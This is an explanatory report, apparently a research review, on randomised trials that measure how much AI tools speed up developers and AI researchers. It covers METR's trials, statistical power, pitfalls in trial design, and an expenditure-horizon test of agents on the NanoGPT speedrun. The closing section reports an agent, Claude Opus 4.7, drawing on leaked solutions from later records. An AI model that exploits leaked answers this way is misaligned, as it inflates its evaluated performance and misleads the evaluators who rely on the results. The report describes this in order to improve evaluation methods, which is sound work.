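The width of the interval in METR's early-2025 trial implies that s was about 0.6. This is a lot of noise: tasks commonly took 1.8 times as long as the equation predicted, or only a little over half as long. With 246 tasks, the standard error is 2 × 0.6/√246, or 0.077. The smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection is 0.21 in log time, or about 24%. To detect an effect of 10%, researchers would need about 1,240 tasks.

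Kelly and colleagues recommend that new claims about AI meet a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This means that a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 0.5% of the time if AI had no effect. With s at 0.6, the stricter threshold raises the number of tasks needed by about 70%.

| True uplift | Tasks needed at the 5% threshold | Tasks needed at the 0.5% threshold |
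|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,240 | 2,110 |
| 1.25x | 230 | 390 |
| 1.5x | 70 | 120 |
| 2x | 24 | 40 |

A small trial seems to be enough to detect a large uplift, but not to estimate its size precisely. If 24 tasks gave an estimate of 2x, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2x to 3.2x, which is too wide to be of much use to a forecaster.

These numbers assume that the tasks are independent, and correlation among one person's tasks raises them. If researchers assign each person to work either with or without AI, they must multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so detecting a 10% effect takes about 3,600 tasks from 180 people. Assigning individual tasks instead avoids most of this increase, because each person works both with and without AI.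 But AI may help some people more than others, and a hundred tasks from one engineer reveal little about how much it helps others. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling developers as well as tasks, their interval became somewhat wider.

A trial with different developers could also give a different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more. This range is only rough, because the assumed variation comes from other fields, but it is a good reason to prefer several trials with different people to one big trial.

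### What can go wrong

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had worked on trials with from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. Most of these trials were in fields other than software, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. But most of the problems they described would also arise in a trial of research engineers.

Participants can't be blinded as they can in a drug trial, because there is no convincing placebo for an AI assistant. They know whether they have AI, and they may work harder or give up sooner because of it. These expectations distort the result if researchers want to isolate what the model can do. But if researchers want to know how AI affects work at a company, expectations are part of the real effect, since engineers there will always know that they are using AI.

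**Practice.** One interviewee thought a complete novice would gain little from AI but might do much better after six months of learning to use it. In METR's early-2025 trial, the main tool was the AI code editor Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. Practitioners suggested measuring experience beforehand, splitting experienced users evenly between the groups and training everyone. Researchers can also check whether the uplift grows during the trial.

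**Changing models.** Another interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while his team was still designing its study, even though the model's name had not changed. Paskov and colleagues consider this the problem most specific to AI. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but it covers more than one version of the model. If the update reaches some participants first, the comparison is no longer valid. Fixing the model version for the whole trial prevents this, but that is easier for the company that owns the model than for outsiders.

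**Control participants may use AI anyway.** They can get a chatbot far more easily than patients in a drug trial can get the experimental drug. If they secretly use AI on 30% of the tasks they are supposed to do without it, a true uplift of 1.5x will look like 1.33x. The practitioners suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating. Paying participants for good results makes their effort more realistic, but also makes cheating more tempting.

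People also sometimes work without AI when they are allowed to use it. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers did not prompt an AI model on about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed. The trial therefore measured the effect of permission to use AI. Suppose permission gives an uplift of 1.17x and people use AI on 80% of the tasks. If permission changes nothing on the rest, the uplift from using AI is about 1.22x.

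Kelly and colleagues would keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, even people who break the rules on AI use, and estimate the effect of actual use separately. This is safer than removing rule-breakers from the data, as some practitioners would, because people may break the rules on their hardest tasks, and removing those tasks would undo the balance that randomisation created.

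**Several agents at once.** Some developers told METR that they struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If an engineer finishes two tasks in the same four hours and logs four hours for each, the trial counts eight hours of work and makes AI look half as useful as it was. Comparing everything a person or team finishes in a month avoids this problem.

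**Unequal quality.** METR's developers also said that having AI could change the code quality, tests or documentation they produced for the same task. Comparing only hours would understate the benefit of AI if developers write extra tests with it, and overstate the benefit if they write sloppy code that someone has to fix later. Researchers can have reviewers grade a sample of the code without knowing how it was written, and can count bugs a few months later.

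Unfinished tasks can also bias the result. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when working without AI, the ones they finish will be quicker on average, and the trial will underestimate the speedup from AI. Researchers should record the hours spent on abandoned tasks and check how much the result changes under pessimistic assumptions about those tasks.

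### What researchers should report

One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that the reports that developers publish with their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Kelly and colleagues respond to this kind of problem with 33 guidelines for planning and reporting trials.

Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register their hypotheses, primary outcome, sample size and analysis plan, and state the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Afterwards, they should list every departure from the plan. They should also report the exact model version, settings and instructions to participants, how the random assignment worked, who was blinded, how closely participants followed the rules and how many dropped out of each group. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers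 to look for harms, such as loss of skill, and to disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing, including free access to it.

One proposal is to trust a trial more when outsiders can check more of it. At the lowest level, researchers only disclose what they did. Above that, they also share data and code, and an independent party confirms that the materials are complete. At the highest level, other people rerun the analysis, try different methods or repeat the trial with new participants.

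Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that small teams may struggle to follow them all. The 0.005 threshold is the most debatable guideline for a trial of AI speedups, because a company that has to run 70% more tasks to meet it may not finish before the next model is out. For forecasting, a timely estimate with an interval that reflects its uncertainty is probably more useful than a late one that passes a stricter test.

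### A trial inside an AI company

Suppose an AI company has 24 research teams of ten people and a new model ready for internal use. The company draws lots to decide when each team gets the model, so that the keenest teams don't automatically go first. Six teams get it immediately and six more get it every two weeks, so the last teams wait six weeks. Teams keep using the previous model while they wait. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse this kind of phased rollout, which adds little burden because companies often can't give a new tool to everybody at once anyway.

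In each two-week period, the researchers compare the teams that have the new model with the teams still waiting, after adjusting for how productive each team was before. Because both groups are measured over the same period, a holiday or a delivery of new chips affects both. The company chooses one primary outcome before the rollout. A reasonable choice is the value of each team's research results, as graded by senior staff from other teams who don't know which model the team had.

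Such a trial could detect only a large gain. If the standard deviation of log output between teams is 0.3 after the adjustment, and each group has 12 teams, the standard error is 2 × 0.3/√24, or 0.12. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 1.4x. Combining the periods would make somewhat smaller gains detectable. Slower steps would give long experiments time to finish, but some teams would have to wait longer for a better tool.

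To measure smaller gains in engineering, the company can run a second trial at the same time. Volunteers from every team do tasks based on the company's past code changes, and a coin flip determines which of the two models they use on each task. The interface looks the same for both models and doesn't show the model's name. For one week, volunteers also do a random third of the tasks without any AI, so the company can compare the difference between the models with the total uplift from AI. METR suggests that more people would agree to work without AI in short, intense experiments, possibly with higher pay.

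The company can also randomise experiment compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much innovation each budget allows. They want to learn how much a shortage of compute holds back the development of better algorithms, which existing data do not show. In this trial, the company would double the compute of a randomly chosen half of the teams in each wave.

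Suppose teams with the old model and normal compute score 100 on average. Teams with the new model score 110, teams with extra compute score 130, and teams with both score 170. The new model then adds 10% at normal compute and 31% with extra compute, which suggests that a shortage of compute was limiting what faster engineers could achieve. If the new model added the same percentage in both cases, its benefit would not depend on the amount of compute, at least within this range.

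A single rollout could not establish a difference that small. Kelly and colleagues note that testing whether one effect depends on another takes about four times the sample. With 24 teams, the trial could detect a difference only if the new model's uplift were about twice as large with extra compute as without it. To detect smaller differences, the company could repeat the experiment with each new model and combine the results, or assign compute to individual projects instead of teams. Doubling a compute budget for a few weeks would reveal little about the effect of a tenfold increase. Ho and Whitfill also warn that checking whether an idea works at the frontier can take a frontier-sized training run.

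Someone has to schedule all this, keep the model versions fixed and follow up on missing forecasts. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a GovAI post drawing on a large trial, argues that the main barrier to more such trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, rather than cost. It also warns that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and recommends a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months. A phased rollout avoids part of this conflict by using the release itself as the experiment.

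Before they see the results, the company and any outside researchers should agree on what they will publish. For its October assessment of Anthropic, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." An uplift trial could avoid much of this conflict between disclosure and confidentiality, because the company can publish the uplift, its confidence interval and the number of teams that dropped out without revealing what any team was working on.

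## Two trials with experienced software developers

Early trials of AI coding tools mostly found gains. Developers recruited through a freelancing site wrote a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, and in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those who had Copilot submitted 26% more pull requests. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 96 Google engineers. All had to edit the same ten files so that a made-up product would log its messages, and half had three AI features in their editor, including code completion. The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the others took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, the estimate was about 21% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.27x. The interval ran from roughly 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result was compatible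 with no gain. Google was also evaluating its own tools, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### METR's early-2025 trial

To measure how much AI helped skilled people with their real work, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits to it. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for new contributions. The trial did not take place at an AI company, but METR sought contributors to popular machine learning projects, and its advertisement listed relevance to AI research as a plus.

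Developers submitted bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function that counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected this to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

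When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, taught them the basics of Cursor in a half-hour call, and sent tips when their screen recordings showed them missing something easy.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks averaged two hours. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. The 19% estimate corrects for this difference. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

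Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up what the AI had written (9%). They also spent somewhat more time idle, and one developer said he went on Twitter while he waited.

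### The gap between perceived and measured speed

Before the tasks, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x, a slowdown. Outside experts were even further off. The 34 economists' forecasts averaged a 39% reduction and the 54 machine learning experts' forecasts averaged 38%, although the experts had read a detailed description of the trial and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast.

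The developers could predict moderately well how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least. So a developer may be able to rank her tasks by how much AI helps while greatly overestimating how much it helps overall.

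Nobody has established why the developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed. AI may have made the work easier but not faster, and they may have mistaken the reduced effort for saved time. Some developers told METR that using AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial ended, 69% kept using Cursor.

In a post about how it presented the results, METR (2025) called the evidence for this gap stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself. The slowdown's confidence interval comes close to zero, so a slightly different sample of tasks might have shown no clear effect. But even at the favourable end of the interval, tasks took 2% longer with AI, while developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. METR considered leading with the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and giving the slowdown less prominence. It decided against this because the slowdown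 was a real measurement and its researchers might have been wrong about which finding would hold in other settings.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Developers could always work without AI, so it would slow them down only if they kept using it where it didn't help, as people who overestimate AI will do. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this over-optimism.

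Another likely cause was how well the developers knew their code. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory. It could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that can run automatically when a developer saves or shares code) for the first time, thought he would have needed three more hours without AI.

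Much of what the developers knew was also not written down. One said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd backwards-compatibility case. The model had never seen the data behind that case, and he found the case very hard to explain to it.

The other two likely causes were that the projects were large and complex and that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all of that work and solved it by hand.

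Becker and colleagues also checked whether the slowdown could have come from weak models or from how they ran or analysed the trial, and found evidence against six such explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it |
| Developers secretly used AI | This happened in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks without AI |
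| Developers left the hardest tasks unfinished | Those who completed every task they had committed to took 21% longer with AI |
| Some tasks had no data on revisions after review | Extreme assumptions about the missing data gave slowdowns of 14% and 23% |
| The result depended on the statistical method | Other methods gave similar results |
| Developers used outdated models | They mostly used the best models available at the time |

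For the other ten causes, the evidence was unclear. For example, AI may have led developers to do more than a task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who said their tasks had grown when they used AI had a smaller slowdown than the others, but if this explanation were right, their slowdown should have been larger.

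Some developers said they overused AI because they were in an experiment about it. Those who reported experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible had larger slowdowns, but the difference wasn't clear. With only 246 tasks, the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, and Becker and colleagues describe even the five likely causes as speculative.

### Objections to the slowdown

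Many readers suspected that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Most of the developers had used chatbots for tens or hundreds of hours, but fewer than half had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues reply that those who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest. Leaving out each person's first few AI tasks, up to the first eight, also made little difference to the slowdown.

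More practice might still have helped, but only two developers had over 50 hours of experience with Cursor, far too few to show the effect of long practice. METR at first knew of only one, who appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. The other later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero.

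One participant, who maintains a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. Over about a month of weekends, he completed nine tasks with AI and ten without. When he asked the agent to write many tests, its tests didn't follow the conventions of the project's existing ones, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then start making mistakes again. He had forecast that the task would take an hour, but it took more than four. He enjoyed having the agent do repetitive work but didn't think it was faster.

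Willison thought the developers' close knowledge of their projects mattered most. He also suspected that their tasks were hard, since someone would have dealt with the easy issues already. Becker and colleagues largely agree, and say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on new projects or in unfamiliar code. However, they have limited evidence on familiarity within the trial. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a guide to the public data, notes that developers only began rating their familiarity with each task halfway through the trial.

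The models also went out of date quickly. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Becker and colleagues never claimed that the slowdown would last, and they had reason to expect it might not. In early experiments on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often get the core of a task right, but they usually failed on other requirements, such as documentation, tests and code style. A model that could also handle those might have saved the developers a lot of time.

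People who relied heavily on AI may also have stayed away from the trial, or participants may have held back some tasks. No developer raised this concern during recruitment, but one said afterwards that they would probably not join another such trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Participants told METR that their tasks were normal work, though on the short side. But at least one held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The trial may therefore have missed some of the work on which AI helped most, even in early 2025.

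Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues on statistical grounds that the design of METR's trial cannot give a precise estimate of the speedup. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have left the AI tasks for when they were tired. What they learned on one task could also have made the next one quicker. And METR's equation assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone. Recht would have preferred a simple comparison of the average times.

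Becker and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of task order, though no developer reported choosing tasks in this way. The assumption of a single effect is less of a problem because a coin flip determined which tasks allowed AI, so the equation still estimates an average effect for these developers, even if AI helped some and hindered others. The simple comparison Recht prefers gives a larger slowdown, of 34%. Recht agrees that people are much too optimistic about how much these tools help.

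The result is much less certain for other groups of developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates a 66% to 79% probability that early-2025 tools slowed people down on average across the populations that such trials might sample. The estimate for METR's own developers hardly changes in that analysis. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI slowed down these 16 people, but only modest evidence that it slowed down experienced developers in general.

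### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They brought more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, developers described their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. By then, many open-source developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision.

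The table shows the percentage change in completion time when developers could use AI. A minus sign means that tasks took less time.

| Group | Change in time | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. The returning developers seem to have gained more than the new ones, but the estimates are only about one standard error apart, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

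The change since early 2025 is harder to attribute to chance. The results for the first trial and the returning developers differ by about 2.3 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. But the AI was not the only thing that changed, because the first result covers all 16 developers, while the second covers only the ten who agreed to return, who were paid less and may have chosen their tasks differently.

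### Why METR called the new figures unreliable

METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what participants told it. But it considered the trial only very weak evidence of how much more, mainly because some developers refused to work without AI and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. One of the original developers told METR that he would like to help again but really liked using AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

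One participant avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If he was right, the trial left out tasks on which his uplift would have been 10x.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer might put up with slow, tedious work for $150 but not for $50, so the lower rate probably made both problems worse, and it makes the two trials harder to compare. METR believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the change, but it did not vary the pay within the trial, so it can't separate the two causes.

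METR considered the remaining problems less serious: some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, some struggled to log their hours while agents ran in parallel, and some produced work of different quality with AI.

### How missing tasks hide a speedup

Suppose a developer's work would take 100 hours without AI, and AI speeds up 70 of those hours by 1.1x and the other 30 by 4x. With AI, the first part takes 63.6 hours and the second takes 7.5, so her true uplift is 100/71.1, or 1.41x. If she withholds the second part from the trial, the trial's estimate will be 1.10x. Adding more developers like her would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 1.41x.

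If she withholds only half of the second part, the trial covers work that would take 85 hours without AI and takes 67.4 hours with it. The measured speedup is then 1.26x, which still leaves out a good part of the gain. Leaving people out of the trial has the same effect as leaving out tasks.

The same arithmetic puts some limits on how much selection could explain. The new developers had a measured uplift of 1.04x. If the trial missed work that AI sped up 4x, that work would have to make up about 41% of all hours (measured by how long the work would take without AI) for the true uplift to be 1.5x, and about 65% for it to be 2x. METR says selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. A true uplift well above the measured one is therefore plausible, but a very large one would require either a lot of missing work or extreme speedups on it.

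Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. In the first trial, such expectations were somewhat useful for ranking tasks, so the withheld tasks probably had above-average speedups. But the expectations were also far too high, so the developer who expected to save 18 hours on a task might have saved far fewer.

### Differences between tasks and developers

Large speedups on the missing tasks would be more plausible if AI had helped much more with some of the submitted tasks than with others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for such differences in METR's data. TFD estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI over the whole sample, 12% less where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% less on the remaining tasks.

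These differences point in the expected direction but are small. An hour is a lot to expect to save on most of these tasks, yet the measured uplift on them was only 1.14x. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and its one-hour cutoff was chosen partly because it produced a larger difference, so even the gap between 12% and 5% could be exaggerated.

TFD then estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a method that pulls extreme results towards the average. This makes sense when each person has completed few tasks, because chance could otherwise make someone look unusually fast. The developer with the largest estimated gain took 25% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.33x.

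To estimate roughly how much selection could matter, TFD supposed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks had the higher speedup found on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, and that the missing developers gained as much as the one who gained most. Combining these assumptions with the observed results gives a 20% reduction in time, or an uplift of 1.25x.

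TFD states that this cannot correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. The calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most favourable ones in the trial. The true uplift could be much higher than 1.25x if many of them were like the task that one developer expected to shrink from 20 hours to two, or lower if developers' expectations were as wrong as they had been in early 2025.

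### Applying the results to AI companies

Neither trial can show how much late-2026 models speed up the staff of AI companies. The first covers models from early 2025, and METR published the results of the second in February 2026. Extrapolating the rise from 0.84x to 1.22x would be unreliable, because the second figure comes from ten people whose tasks were partly selected. Pay, participants and the tasks they submitted also changed between the trials, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone.

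Research engineers also differ from the developers in these trials in ways that would tend to make their uplift higher. They probably have more practice with AI, and their colleagues can teach them what it does well. At a fast-growing company, many people work on code that someone else wrote, and the first trial suggests that AI is more useful there. A script for a single experiment doesn't have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old open-source project.

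On the other hand, an error in research code can make an experiment give the wrong answer without crashing it. An engineer might therefore need longer to check the AI's work than a developer who can run a set of tests, and she might lose days of computing time if she missed the error. Neither trial measured how much time is lost in these ways.

Both trials assigned AI use task by task, so they missed any gains from reorganising a team's work around agents. Neither measured how much waiting for chips limits the benefit. Both also measured average effects, but if a few researchers are responsible for much of a company's progress, AI's effect on their work may matter more than its effect on a typical engineer's.

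The gap between perceived and measured speed is a good reason to be cautious about AI company staff's estimates of their own productivity, but it doesn't show how large a correction to make. The developers in the first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 4x that Anthropic's research staff reported by 1.5 would give about 2.7x, but this assumes that they make the same error as 16 open-source developers did with much weaker tools. The staff could be more accurate because they have had more practice, or less accurate because it is hard to imagine working without AI once they have stopped doing so.

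## Trials and tests on fixed AI research tasks

In its late-2025 trial, METR could not measure how much AI helped on the tasks that developers kept out of the study. Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. It also lets researchers compare people's progress after each hour, which would mean little if one person were fixing a bug and another were adding a feature.

The loss of realism can favour AI, because researchers tend to choose tasks that a computer can score quickly. Such tasks suit AI agents, which can try hundreds of variants. METR warns that using only such tasks to represent AI research could overstate how useful agents are.

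### METR's pilot with two models

METR used a fixed task in its November 2026 pilot, which compared Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples.)

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x (8/4.4). The speedup is in working hours, not in how fast the script ran. The participants with Fable 5 still had about 3.6 hours left to improve the script further.

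Active human time doesn't include the time an agent spends running experiments while its user is away. If Fable 5 did more unattended work than Opus 4.6, some of the gain may have come from extra computing time. A company with a shortage of chips would then benefit less than one with idle chips.

The pilot used only one task, and Fable 5 might have found more or fewer improvements in a different script. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes standardised task libraries as an emerging solution to problems with uplift trials. A library would let researchers check whether a result like 1.8x holds across many tasks. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its research posts.

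### What the pilot says about uplift over no AI

Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it did not measure how much Opus 4.6 helped compared with no AI, and Fable 5's total uplift depends on that. If Opus 4.6 gave people a 2x uplift on this task, Fable 5 gave them 3.6x. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as early-2025 tools slowed down the developers in METR's first trial (0.84x), Fable 5 gave them only 1.5x.

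A second trial could compare Opus 4.6 with no AI. Multiplying the speedups from the two trials would give Fable 5's speedup over no AI only if both trials measured the time to reach the same result. For example, if engineers without AI needed 20 hours to reach the script speed that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours and the Fable 5 group reached in 4.4, the uplift would be 2.5x for Opus 4.6 and 4.5x for Fable 5.

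Now suppose the first few improvements are easy and take three hours without AI, two with Opus 4.6 and 1.5 with Fable 5, so the uplifts are only 1.5x and 2x. If the second trial covered only these improvements, it would measure a 1.5x uplift for Opus 4.6. Multiplying that by the pilot's 1.8x would give 2.7x for Fable 5, which is wrong for both the easy improvements and the full task.

The comparison is more useful to a company that wants to know whether to switch models, since its engineers would otherwise use the old model rather than work without AI. Repeating the task with each new model would also show how quickly the tools are improving, even if their total uplift remained uncertain.

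### The expenditure horizon

Eight hours is short for research, and an agent that beats a person over one day might fall behind over a month. In its July note, METR proposes measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent working alone would make the same progress on a problem. The agent is the better choice only when the budget is smaller than that.

Researchers can estimate it in four steps:

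1. Choose a problem with a numerical score, such as the time a program takes to run, and a starting point that people have already worked hard to improve.
2. Estimate how much people's time it takes to improve the score by 1%, and convert this to money. On a graph of improvement against spending, this gives a straight line for humans.
3. Let the agent work on the problem and plot its best result so far against what it has spent on AI use and on experiments.
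4. Find the point where the agent's curve falls back to the human line. The spending at that point is the expenditure horizon.

Suppose a 1% improvement costs $2,500 of people's time. An agent finds a 0.8% improvement with its first $500, while people would have needed $2,000. It then slows down, reaches 1.2% after spending $3,000 in total, and finds nothing more. People would also have reached 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

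Spending another $500 to run the agent again may not get the company another 0.8%. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches strips them quickly, and running it again doesn't help it reach the higher ones.

The method assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. An agent that never fell behind people would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if agents never fell behind on any of the work that goes into frontier models, that would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

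### The cost of a 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, but they can change almost anything about how the model is built and trained. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of this work has been useful elsewhere. For example, Muon, a widely adopted method for updating a model during training, was invented for the contest.

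To find out how much work a record takes, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 140 hours in total and improved training time by a combined 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1% improvement. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

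This figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which alone gives a range of about 11 to 26 hours. One contributor had also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. He had set 18 records, so counting that time would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours for the six records.

The human line is straight only if each further 1% reduction in training time costs about the same. METR found that this cost was surprisingly stable as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect improvements to get harder to find. METR doubts that the cost would stay stable over a wider range.

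### How six AI agents did

METR then had six AI models work on the code behind record 78, from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend about $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will sometimes measure an improvement that is only luck. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

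None of the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 survived these checks, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR estimates that people had put $250,000 of work into the speedrun in total, and concludes that agents working alone had so far barely affected its progress.

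The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these two models' work and judged that about 70% of their ideas were good enough to merge. But he would have rejected some of the more effective ones, so only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would have counted. That leaves improvements of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which people could have made for roughly $2,250 and $1,250.

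The maintainer's favourite change, by GPT-5.5, altered how the program loads its training text and saved about 0.4%. He rejected a trick that stopped updating part of the network once the model was very close to the target, because it was too specific to that target. He described most of the agents' other work as "fiddling with knobs". Most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 versions of the code combined the same few settings in different ways.

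The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the improvement at the crossing point, where people overtake the agent, should change less than the horizon itself. For Opus 4.8, this is true if people are more expensive than METR thought. The improvement is 1.3% if people need $2,500 to make a 1% improvement, and 1.4% if they need $10,000. But if they need $1,000, they overtake Opus 4.8 when it has improved the code by only 0.12%. The improvement at the crossing point is therefore also uncertain.

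Other factors affected the result in both directions. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less, though it doubts the agents would have found much more. Record 78 already included some improvements by AI, which left less for the agents to find. METR could not rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on NanoGPT, which would make the models look better than they are at new problems.

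### Leaked answers and cheating

A public task can also become useless once its solutions are in a model's training data. METR first started the agents from a record set in November 2024, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records. METR discarded those runs. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could recall any. An uplift trial on a fixed task also needs to check whether the models can already recall solutions.

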